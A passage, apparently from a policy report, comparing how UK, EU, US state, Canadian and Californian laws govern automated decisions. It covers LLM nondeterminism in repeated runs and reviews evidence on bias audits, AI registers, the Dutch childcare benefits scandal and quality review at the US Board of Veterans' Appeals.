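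The same weakness affects evidence of human oversight, which the AI Act requires deployers to assign to competent people. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that firms tend to rely on an organisation chart. It recommends a named reviewer with stated powers, a rule on when to intervene, a route for passing problems up, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally, which is the hardest of the four to produce if no oversight took place.

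Metcalf and colleagues argue that better documents are not enough unless people can dispute them. They want the public to be able to see assessments and challenge both the developer's claims and the regulator's judgement of those claims, as courts allow with environmental impact assessments. Their argument is based mainly on the United States, where courts have often failed to recognise harm done by computer systems. In the EU, access requests already give individuals a small part of this power, since a claimant who knows what happened in their own case can spot a false entry that an auditor would miss.

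### When the same input gives a different answer

Unlike a points system, a large language model may give different results for the same input. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested 14 commercial services, which offered seven models between them, on whether public documents about blood glucose meters met particular requirements. Every service received the same 70 requests five times on each of two days, with the most predictable settings it accepted. Twelve of the 14 gave different verdicts on at least one repeated request. In one case, five identical requests to Claude Opus 5.5 produced one "Satisfied", one "Not satisfied" and three "Cannot determine".

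On the first day, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests and cited different passages on 23. A reviewer who relies on a model's stated reasons may therefore be reading one of several explanations the model could have produced.

Running a claim again may produce a different answer, and the reviewer can't tell from that alone which answer was right. The office should therefore save the original input and output instead of counting on recreating them. Repeated runs can still help a reviewer. If the system refuses a claim three times out of five, the outcome depended partly on chance, and the claimant has a strong case for individual review.

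An organisation that runs its own model can remove much of the variation in the model's answers. Suzuki ran a freely available model, Gemma 4 31B, in a mode that prevents its answers from depending on the other requests the computer is handling. All 700 outputs were identical. With that mode off and eight senders working at once, the wording changed on 58 of the 70 requests and the verdict on five. The mode made the run 18% longer. Suzuki works for the company that built this setup and tested it on documents rather than people's claims, but the comparison changed only one setting, so it is good evidence that the setting caused the difference.

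The "system version" field needs more than a model's name. In the same tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited different passages on 11 requests through its developer's service and on one through Amazon's. Suzuki's system gave different outputs on a different type of processor. The record should therefore include the service, the settings and, where the organisation knows it, the hardware. Reproducing a decision doesn't show that it was correct, because a system can wrongly refuse the same person every time.

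Finding out which step in a chain of model calls caused a refusal is even harder. Mahale argues that an investigator must be able to change one step and rerun the rest with the same random choices, so the designers must have recorded those choices from the start. In an invented four-step example, rerunning without reusing those choices made a step with no influence look exactly as important as the decisive one. Mahale has not tried the method on a live system.

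Mahale also says that a recorded rule, with no model involved, should produce the final decision, which is an easier requirement to meet. In the hypothetical office, a language model could read the salary from a payslip while the points system decided the claim. A reviewer could then check the model's figure against the payslip and redo the sum by hand.

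## How do current laws divide the work between system duties and individual review?

Records that let a reviewer redo a decision are useful only if the law lets someone request a review or requires the organisation to check its decisions without being asked. Under the EU's GDPR, the prohibition in Article 22, the right to human intervention and the general accountability duties can all apply to the same automated refusal. Other lawmakers have kept some of these rules and dropped others, and several revised their choices in 2025 and 2026.

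### The UK replaces a ban with a right of challenge

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, so Article 22 still governs a loan refusal from January 2026.

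Article 22A still covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In the EU, that test comes from guidelines, not the law itself. In the UK, anyone applying the test must also consider how far the organisation reached the decision through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A lender whose staff follow a score bought from another company would have to address this, although the CJEU's ruling on SCHUFA does not bind UK courts.

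Article 22B keeps a prohibition on decisions that use sensitive data unless the controller has explicit consent or a substantial public interest. A decision based on substantial public interest must also be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law. For all other data, the controller can rely on almost any of the ordinary grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The main exception is a new list of pre-approved purposes, such as preventing crime, which cannot justify a significant decision made solely by a machine.

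A UK lender that refuses everyone with a credit score below 600 no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the loan contract. It has to weigh its interest in fast, cheap decisions against the interests of applicants, and most lenders will probably conclude that their own interest outweighs the applicants'.

Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the controller must give people information about the decisions it has taken about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The duty to inform improves on the EU's Article 22(3), which does not mention it.

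Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. They can add to the safeguards but cannot amend Article 22C. A government could still weaken the rules by declaring that a light check is meaningful, since the safeguards would then not apply.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's view that the law has moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains that the guidance has to cover both the relaxed rules for ordinary data and the stricter ones for sensitive data. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. In June, the ICO's page,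 *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), still presented the text as a draft and kept the previous version available until the new one is final, although the previous version interprets an article that Parliament has repealed.

For ordinary data, UK law now in effect lets an organisation automate decisions until someone objects, which is the reading of Article 22 that the CJEU rejected. The reform did not remove the lender's system duties, as it must still carry out a DPIA and prove that it complies with the data protection principles. But the lender no longer needs a special justification before the first automatic refusal, and more of the protection now depends on requests that most people never make, judging by evidence from other systems.

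### The EU's proposal to loosen Article 22

The European Commission proposed a smaller step in the same direction in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. The proposal would restate Article 22 as a rule allowing solely automated decisions on the existing grounds of contract, law and consent, instead of a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critique from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban.

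The other change, to the contract exception, would probably matter more in practice. It would allow a decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Under the Article 29 Working Party's strict reading, an employer with 80 applicants for a job would struggle to rely on this exception, because a manager could read 80 applications. Under the proposal, that would not count against automation, but the employer would still have to offer human intervention to applicants who asked for it.

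The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, at first seemed ready to reject both changes. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to keep the structure of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). By May, Agence Europe had reported a compromise whose preamble restated the individual right (*Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*).

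The June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) appears to split the two changes. Its recital 38 describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but adds that the fact that a human could make the decision does not prevent a controller from automating it. If several automated methods work equally well, the controller should choose the least intrusive. This condition does not require comparing automated methods with a human decision, which is the comparison that would help the applicant.

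The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the main amendments, on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but mentions no further change to Article 22. The June draft therefore remains the better guide to what the member states want on this point. Parliament has yet to agree its position. In *Who in the EU Parliament fights for your privacy*, the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament had tabled on the GDPR and online privacy rules. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament should be ready in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only then, and Article 22 continues to apply unchanged in the meantime.

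The package would also change the rules on DPIAs, which support individual review. Each national authority now publishes its own list of processing that requires a DPIA. Under the Council's June draft, the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of those authorities, would publish a single EU list, a second list of processing that needs no DPIA, and a common template and method. The Commission could then adopt the Board's template in an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of an EU law. These changes would give the lender little new freedom, because Article 35 of the GDPR itself requires a DPIA for automatic refusals. A common template could help an authority compare lenders' assessments.

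The change to access requests is more worrying. Controllers can already refuse excessive requests, and the June draft gives an example of an abusive one, in which someone makes a request to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation. That example is fairly narrow, but people often request their data to prepare for a dispute, and a controller may be tempted to treat a refused applicant's motives as suspicious.

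A separate Commission proposal of May 2025 would exempt organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping Article 30 records unless their processing is likely to be high-risk. A small lender that refuses loans automatically would therefore still have to keep its record.

### Colorado gives up its system duties

Colorado is the clearest example of a legislature dropping system duties in favour of individual rights. Its 2024 AI Act would have required organisations using high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. It would also have given people notice, an explanation and a chance to appeal. The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), this means the 2024 Act will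 never apply.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). For employers, Proskauer's *Colorado's AI law gets major rewrite* lists hiring, promotion, pay and performance management. The legislature dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). A news summary, Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, reports that duties at the point of decision have replaced system-wide duties. The new duties include notice before use, records kept for three years, a plain-language explanation, a right to correct data and meaningful human review.

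A Colorado lender would therefore have to tell the applicant with the stranger's unpaid bill on her record that a tool influenced the refusal, explain the refusal, let her correct the entry and have a person review the decision. These rights would give her nearly everything she needs, but they would do little for people refused because the threshold is too high. Other laws against discrimination in lending and employment still apply, but SB 26-189 itself no longer requires the lender to check its refusals for patterns.

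Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The state's Attorney General must adopt rules on the required disclosures by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

### California and Canada let one protection stand in for another

California's privacy regulator issued detailed regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use automated tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those tools. The regulations bind for-profit companies above certain sizes, not public bodies, and cover decisions on lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the tool's output, analyses it together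 with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The EU guidelines use much the same test.

The company must tell people before it uses the tool and, on request, explain how the tool worked in their case. It must also let people opt out of the automated decision, unless they can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result. Most companies will probably prefer to offer the appeal, since an opt-out means building a manual process in advance for an unknown number of people, while an appeal costs money only when someone contests the outcome.

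The regulations go further for hiring and university admissions, where requirements on the system can replace individual review entirely. An employer that uses a tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The exception doesn't prescribe a particular test, so a rejected applicant has to trust the employer's judgment that the tool works or persuade a regulator to question it, which is hard because the employer holds the results for all the other applicants.

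Companies must also complete a risk assessment before they use such a tool, and record the names and positions of the people who reviewed or approved the assessment. One approver must have a say in whether the processing goes ahead. This comes closer than most laws to identifying who is responsible for a system, though the person who approves an assessment may not have chosen the system's threshold. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess tools already in use. California's separate employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

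Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal government policy rather than a statute, has bound federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that make or recommend administrative decisions. Before launching a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a scored questionnaire on matters such as the people affected, the data and how reversible the effects are. It must publish the result. The score places the system at one of four levels, from brief and reversible effects to permanent ones.

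The duties increase with the level. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. A level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. Requirements for notice, outside expert review and explanation also increase. At every level, the department must tell clients how they can challenge a decision. An assistant deputy minister, or someone else the head of the department names, is responsible for meeting the Directive's requirements.

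Departments also earn points for safeguards on the questionnaire, which lets them exchange one kind of protection for another. The questions about impact produce a raw score, and level III starts at 51% of the maximum. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards can deduct 15% from its raw score. Suppose a benefits system scores 55%. Without the deduction, it is at level III, and an official must decide each case. With the deduction, its score falls to about 47%, which puts it at level II, where it can refuse claims on its own.

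That exchange is defensible if the safeguards prevent more wrong refusals than officials would. A department earns credit for steps such as checking its data for bias, keeping an audit trail and letting clients challenge decisions. But it reports these steps itself, and a plan to test for bias does not show how many people the system will wrongly refuse. The invented benefits office could earn the points without changing its threshold of 50. Canada reduces the risk a little by requiring departments to monitor outcomes after launch and to publish the assessment, so outsiders can dispute it.

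### The EU AI Act adds system duties and an explanation

The EU's AI Act imposes most of its duties on the providers that develop high-risk systems, but the deployers that use them also have some. The high-risk list includes systems for recruiting and managing workers, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding on public benefits. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must monitor the system and, if it sees a serious risk, stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them.

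Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and lenders and life and health insurers that use the systems on the list. A private employer that screens CVs does not have to carry one out, although its tool is also high-risk. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how human oversight will work, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. If a DPIA already covers some of this, the new assessment supplements it.

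The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's result, whereas an authority normally sees a DPIA only when it asks. Someone outside the company would therefore at least receive a document on who might lose out from the lender's scoring. The Act does not require the document to include the number of creditworthy people whom the threshold excludes. It sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 26 but not for breaches of Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

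Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also applies when a human made the decision with the system's help, a case that Article 22 of the GDPR does not usually cover. But it does not include a right to a fresh decision. If a loan officer properly considered an applicant's file along with a system's score, the applicant could learn why the lender refused her and still have no right under either law to have the decision reviewed.

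Most of these duties do not apply yet. A separate, AI-only part of the omnibus package moved the start date for the listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Council adopted this part on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The Act also largely exempts systems on the market before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

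Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its original start date of August 2026. Deployers may argue that it has little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk also apply. If that argument fails, a deployer may for now have to explain a decision without having been required to oversee the system or keep its logs.

### Platform workers get both

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, whether they are employees or self-employed. It combines system duties and individual review more closely than any other law here. Suppose a delivery app scores couriers on speed, customer ratings and the share of orders they accept, and suspends those with a combined score below 70.

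The platform must tell couriers in writing, by their first working day, that it uses such a system and what the system's main parameters and their relative importance are. It must warn them before changes that affect their working conditions. It must also carry out a DPIA, seek the views of the couriers and their representatives, and give the representatives a copy. The GDPR alone does not require the controller to share the DPIA with them.

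At least every two years, the platform must evaluate, with the workers' representatives, how the system's individual decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. The staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the Directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so, which may make them less reluctant to challenge their employer's system.

A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a courier's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The platform must give the courier written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect. The courier can discuss the decision with the platform's designated contact person and ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks.

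If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, where it can't, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, including, if appropriate, changing the system or no longer using it. For example, the app might count the time a courier spends waiting at restaurants as her own delay, in breach of her contract. If one courier wins on that point, the platform cannot restore her account and keep suspending others for the same reason, which is roughly what the Australian department did in Robodebt.

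The duty applies only when rights have been infringed, so a threshold of 70 that is lawful but pointlessly strict would have to be identified in the two-yearly evaluation. The Directive does not give the workers' representatives a veto. A manager may also approve the app's proposals without much thought, as people often do. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. If a state is late, a courier generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private platform.

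### The laws side by side

| Law | Decisions covered | Assessment before use | Named person | Notice | Human review | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | DPIA, under the general rules | None for the system's settings | Information about decisions taken | On request | ICO and courts |
| EU AI Act | Decisions that high-risk AI makes or assists | Fundamental rights assessment for some deployers | People assigned to oversight | Yes, and an explanation on request | None in the Act; GDPR rights still apply | Market surveillance authorities |
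| EU Platform Work Directive | Decisions about platform workers that a system makes or supports | DPIA, shared with workers' representatives | Contact person for explanations | Main parameters and their importance | Reply within two weeks; a human decides on suspension and termination | Data protection and other national authorities, and courts |
| Canada's Directive | Federal decisions that a system makes or recommends | Published impact assessment | Senior official | More detail at higher levels | Human decision at levels III and IV; existing appeals at all levels | Mainly inside government |
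| California's regulations | Significant business decisions without real human involvement | Risk assessment | Approvers on record | Before use | Appeal or opt-out, with exceptions for hiring and admissions | Privacy agency and Attorney General |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Consequential decisions that a tool materially influences | None among its main duties | None among its main duties | Before use, and an explanation | Yes | Attorney General writes the disclosure rules |

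Colorado replaces system duties with individual review, and the UK has replaced a prohibition with it. The Commission's proposal would make a similar but more limited change. In California and Canada, evidence about the system sometimes reduces what the individual can demand. The AI Act adds system duties to the GDPR's existing individual rights, while the Platform Work Directive introduces both. Finland also combines them for public bodies, which can automate refusals only if they offer a free human review.

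Which decisions a law covers matters as much as which duties it imposes. If a loan officer seriously considers a file and treats a score as one factor among several, the decision falls outside the UK and Californian rules. In Colorado, the applicant may still have a right to human review, because the score only has to have materially influenced the outcome. Colorado therefore covers more decisions than the UK but, unlike UK data protection law, does not require the lender to assess the system first.

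Few of these laws identify a person who is accountable for the parameters. Canada's comes closest, making a senior official accountable for the system as a whole. The platform's contact person must be able to explain a suspension to the courier, and the people overseeing a system under the AI Act must be able to intervene when it goes wrong, but none of them has to be the person who set the threshold at 70.

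## Do system duties work in practice?

Several of these duties have applied long enough for researchers, auditors and regulators to check how organisations responded. Some organisations ignored the duty or decided that it did not cover them. Others produced the required document but put little in it that an outsider could use. In the most troubling cases, an organisation carried out its check, found a problem and continued anyway.

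### Deciding that the duty does not apply

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). They must also publish the results, and an independent auditor must repeat the audit every year.

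The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The ratio does not measure whether the tool picks the right people, so a tool that rejected nine in ten qualified applicants of each sex could still get a ratio of 1. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to change a tool that does badly, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

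In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the information a job applicant should be able to find. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and only 13 had posted a notice.

A missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, uses no automated tool, or thinks its tool falls outside the rules. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, the law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially assists" it. The city's rules define this as a tool whose output is the only factor, the most important factor or a reason to override other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool fits. One that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can skip the audit, and an applicant has no way to check. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. That may be because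 the tools were fair or because employers with worse results did not publish them.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, then examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The following figures come from a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17. The city had received two complaints. When the auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, the city routed three correctly.

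Two complaints in two years is a poor basis for enforcement. An agency that relies on complaints has the same weakness as individual review, since few rejected applicants will know that a tool never had its required audit.

The city has promised improvements, and DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement. The city's control over its own tools has also been criticized. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports on another state audit, which found that the city relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. A spokesman replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting or more tools.

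Canada's published impact assessments have had a similar coverage problem. In April 2024 researchers published a database of about 300 automated tools in the federal government, while the official register held 18 assessments, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The directive covers only administrative decisions, and many of those tools probably played no part in any, so the real gap is smaller than it looks.

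The government has since published its first federal AI register, in which *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) counts 409 systems at 42 departments and agencies. The systems are now easier to find, but nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. The entries give a system's purpose, users and vendor but do not classify its impact, so a reader still can't tell which of the 409 needed an assessment and never had one.

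American agencies can also move a system out of the category that carries the duties. Each year they publish an inventory of their AI uses, and those that significantly affect people's rights or safety must meet extra requirements. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, matched entries for the same systems across three years. They found 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. In 2025, after the government merged the two classes into a single "high-impact" category, 44 of those uses fell outside it.

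Agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for those 44. Most gave either no reason for the change or a stock sentence. Some of the new labels may be correct, and agencies may still carry out checks they no longer report, but outsiders cannot tell.

### Documents that tell outsiders little

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for public bodies to publish how and why they use an algorithmic tool. It was voluntary at first, and *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) counts fewer than ten tools on it in 2022. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports more than 70 records by May 2025. By the end of 2025, departments had published a record for every covered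 tool they had identified by March. The total had reached 125 when *Designing transparency for government AI* appeared in 2026.

That is a real improvement, but the government's target covers only the tools that departments themselves identified and leaves out the many public bodies attached to those departments. Pi and colleagues point out that nobody verifies the records and that there is no penalty for failing to publish one.

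One example of an outdated record concerns a tool for predicting domestic abuse. Hampshire and Thames Valley police published the record in 2022, before using the tool. It lists 46 risk factors and says an impact assessment will follow before deployment. By 2025 nobody had updated the record, and it still contained no assessment. Other sources revealed that the police had put the tool on hold. The police may not have broken their promise, since they had not deployed the tool, but someone relying on the record would not know whether officers were using the tool.

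Few registers do much to help people challenge a decision. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They found a field for appeals in only one source, the US federal inventory, and a field for risks in two. These counts probably understate what some registers contain, because Pi and colleagues found information on risk and impact assessments in British records. The general pattern is still plausible, with almost every register giving a system's name and purpose but few explaining what people harmed by the system can do.

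Requiring more information does not guarantee that agencies will provide it. The American inventory covered 21 of the 23 kinds of information that Das and Guha looked for, the most of any source, but had the lowest average completion rate, at about 55%. Das and colleagues found that agencies left fewer required answers blank as the inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Entries often named someone who could correct a system's output but rarely explained how that person weighed it against other evidence. Agencies reported an established operator training programme for fewer than one in five high-impact uses. An inventory can therefore record that a human is involved without providing evidence that the involvement is meaningful.

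Since February 2025, Australia has required its federal agencies to publish statements on their use of AI. A year later, a team led from the University of Sydney found that many statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

Controllers need not publish their DPIAs, so nobody can make a comparable count of them, and there is little research on their quality. The public mostly learns about DPIAs when a regulator investigates a controller, as happened with the Dutch tax administration.

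### The Dutch childcare benefits case

For years, the Dutch tax administration's childcare benefit office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, which drove many of them into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The office had duties that applied whether or not a parent complained. Dutch law, and from May 2018 the GDPR, required it to have a legal basis for each use of personal data and to treat people fairly. The finance minister, as controller, was responsible for both. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the office had broken these duties in three ways and fined the minister (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

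First, it kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which did not affect whether they qualified. Second, it used nationality to look for organised fraud. In 2014, for example, one suspicion led staff to request data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had claimed a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,074 people who had claimed childcare benefit. Third, the office ran a self-learning risk model that scored every application and each month sent the 100 highest-scoring ones to staff for a manual check. From March 2016 at the latest, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The regulator found the searches and the indicator discriminatory.

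Article 22 would probably not have helped the parents whom the model selected. An employee assessed each of their applications, so the decisions appear not to have been solely automated. The unfairness was in whom the office chose to check, and a parent who saw only her own file could not have discovered it.

The tax administration also kept a fraud blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), with entries on more than 270,000 people. According to a second decision by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also titled *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), staff often failed to record that an investigation had cleared someone, so the suspicion remained. The administration automatically rejected some requests for a payment plan because the person was on the list. It did not tell people that they were listed, even when they asked to see their data, so they could hardly contest their entries.

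The tax administration assessed the blacklist in its own DPIA between November 2018 and January 2019 and concluded that the processing did not comply with the GDPR. It then kept using the list for another 13 months. It also asked its data protection officer for advice more than a year late, after journalists had raised questions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The office starts using the risk model and searching by nationality; the blacklist opens in November |
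| March 2016 | The model uses nationality by this date |
| April 2017 | The regulator receives a tip-off about dual nationality |
| October 2018 | The office removes nationality from the model |
| January 2019 | The DPIA concludes that the blacklist breaks the GDPR |
| February 2020 | The tax administration switches the blacklist off |
| July 2020 | The regulator reports on the use of nationality |
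| November 2021 | First fine: €2.75 million |
| April 2022 | Second fine: €3.7 million |

The regulator took 39 months after the tip-off to produce its report and another 16 to impose the first fine. The second fine included €1 million for having no legal basis, €750,000 for inaccurate data and €450,000 for consulting the data protection officer too late. The whole fine came to less than €14 for each person on the list and was paid with public money.

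The minister accepted the findings in both cases. By April 2022 the tax administration had written to about 200,000 people on the blacklist, and about half of them had learned why they were on it. The regulator was still pressing the tax administration over its selection tools in August 2025.

The investigation may have achieved more than the fines. All three uses of nationality ended after the tip-off and before the regulator published its report. That timing does not prove the investigation caused the change. Still, the office had broken its duties for years before anyone outside asked about its use of nationality.

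### A randomised test of quality control

The best test of whether internal checks prevent wrong decisions comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where people, not computers, decide appeals from veterans whose benefit claims have failed. For nearly 15 years, the Board picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and had a team of lawyers check them for legal errors. If the lawyers found one, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

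Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, 2019) used the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases. One of the researchers, David Ames, had headed the quality review office. The Board chose drafts for review at random, so the reviewed cases should have resembled the others. If the reviews worked, the court above the Board should have sent back a smaller share of the reviewed decisions than of the rest. The researchers found no appreciable difference, and with so many cases they could have detected even a small one.

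They concluded that the programme's design was probably to blame. The Board also used the programme's results to measure its own accuracy, so a reviewer who flagged more errors would have made the Board look worse. The Board reported accuracy above 90%, although the court sent back most of the decisions that veterans appealed to it. Veterans tend to appeal the weaker decisions, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but the gap is still wide enough to be a concern. Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, argue that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve and gave Congress no meaningful way to judge it.

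The Board still reviews a random sample of drafts and now monitors what happens to its decisions in court. But the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Board had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* reports that pending "higher-level reviews", a step before the Board, have doubled since President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

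The study applies only partly to automated systems. Judges make different mistakes in different cases, whereas a bad threshold repeats the same mistake, which should make it easier to find in a sample. If the invented benefits office checked a random 5% of its 100,000 claims, it would correct only about 225 of the 4,500 wrong refusals, even if its staff never missed an error. But the same sample would show roughly how many eligible people the office was refusing, and the office could use that to move the threshold from 50 points to 70 and avoid 2,700 wrong refusals. The check is therefore far more useful if someone is required to act on the pattern.

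### Where organisations did better

In the UK, the number of records rose when they became compulsory and had a public deadline. However, deadlines work best for things that are easy to count, and the police tool's record remained out of date despite the increase.

Who writes an assessment also seems to matter. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that Canadian assessments, which IT departments had often handled alone at first, improved when lawyers and subject experts worked on them with technical staff. Nearly half of the published assessments come from the immigration agency, so the improvement may largely reflect one organisation's practice. The evidence also rests on the judgement of people involved in the process, not on a blind comparison of documents.

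In the American inventories too, whether the public learned more about a system depended mostly on which agency ran it. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer about the same systems in both 2024 and 2025. One agency supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and another accounted for 84% of those that disappeared.

Outside checks uncovered the most. New York's state auditors found many more problems than the city had, and the Dutch regulator established facts that people on the blacklist could not have obtained by asking. Both could examine many cases without waiting for the people affected to object. But both were slow. The New York audit appeared more than two years after enforcement began, and the Dutch regulator took even longer.

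None of the studies of registers or bias audits measured how many people received a wrong decision before and after the duty applied. The British government's evaluation in March 2026 concerned public understanding and trust, not errors. Investigators tend to examine systems that have already gone wrong, so there is little record of offices that assessed a system, found a fault and quietly fixed it. An employer in New York that dropped a biased hiring tool after a private test would be counted in the 2024 study among the 373 employers with no published audit, along with any that had ignored the law.

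## How can system duties support individual review?

In Robodebt, review gave the department the information it needed to correct its system, but nobody had to use that information. Testing can also support review, since an office that tests its system learns things that would help a reviewer.

The most basic way system duties can support individual review is by providing a record that both sides can see. In the hypothetical benefits office, the claimant whose old salary was still in the tax register could point to the wrong entry if he received the record of his refusal before the review. A right like France's to be told the parameters and their weighting would give him most of what he needs. But he could not judge from the record of one case whether 40 points for a missing document is sensible.

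### Explanations drawn from the impact assessment

The office should have considered the weights in its DPIA. Kaminski and Malgieri's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2019) proposes that controllers also use the DPIA to produce explanations for the people affected. They argue that lawyers have focused on whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation and neglected how its individual rights and system duties interact. In their view, the DPIA is part of both, because it governs the system and can also be one of the safeguards that Article 22 requires for individuals.

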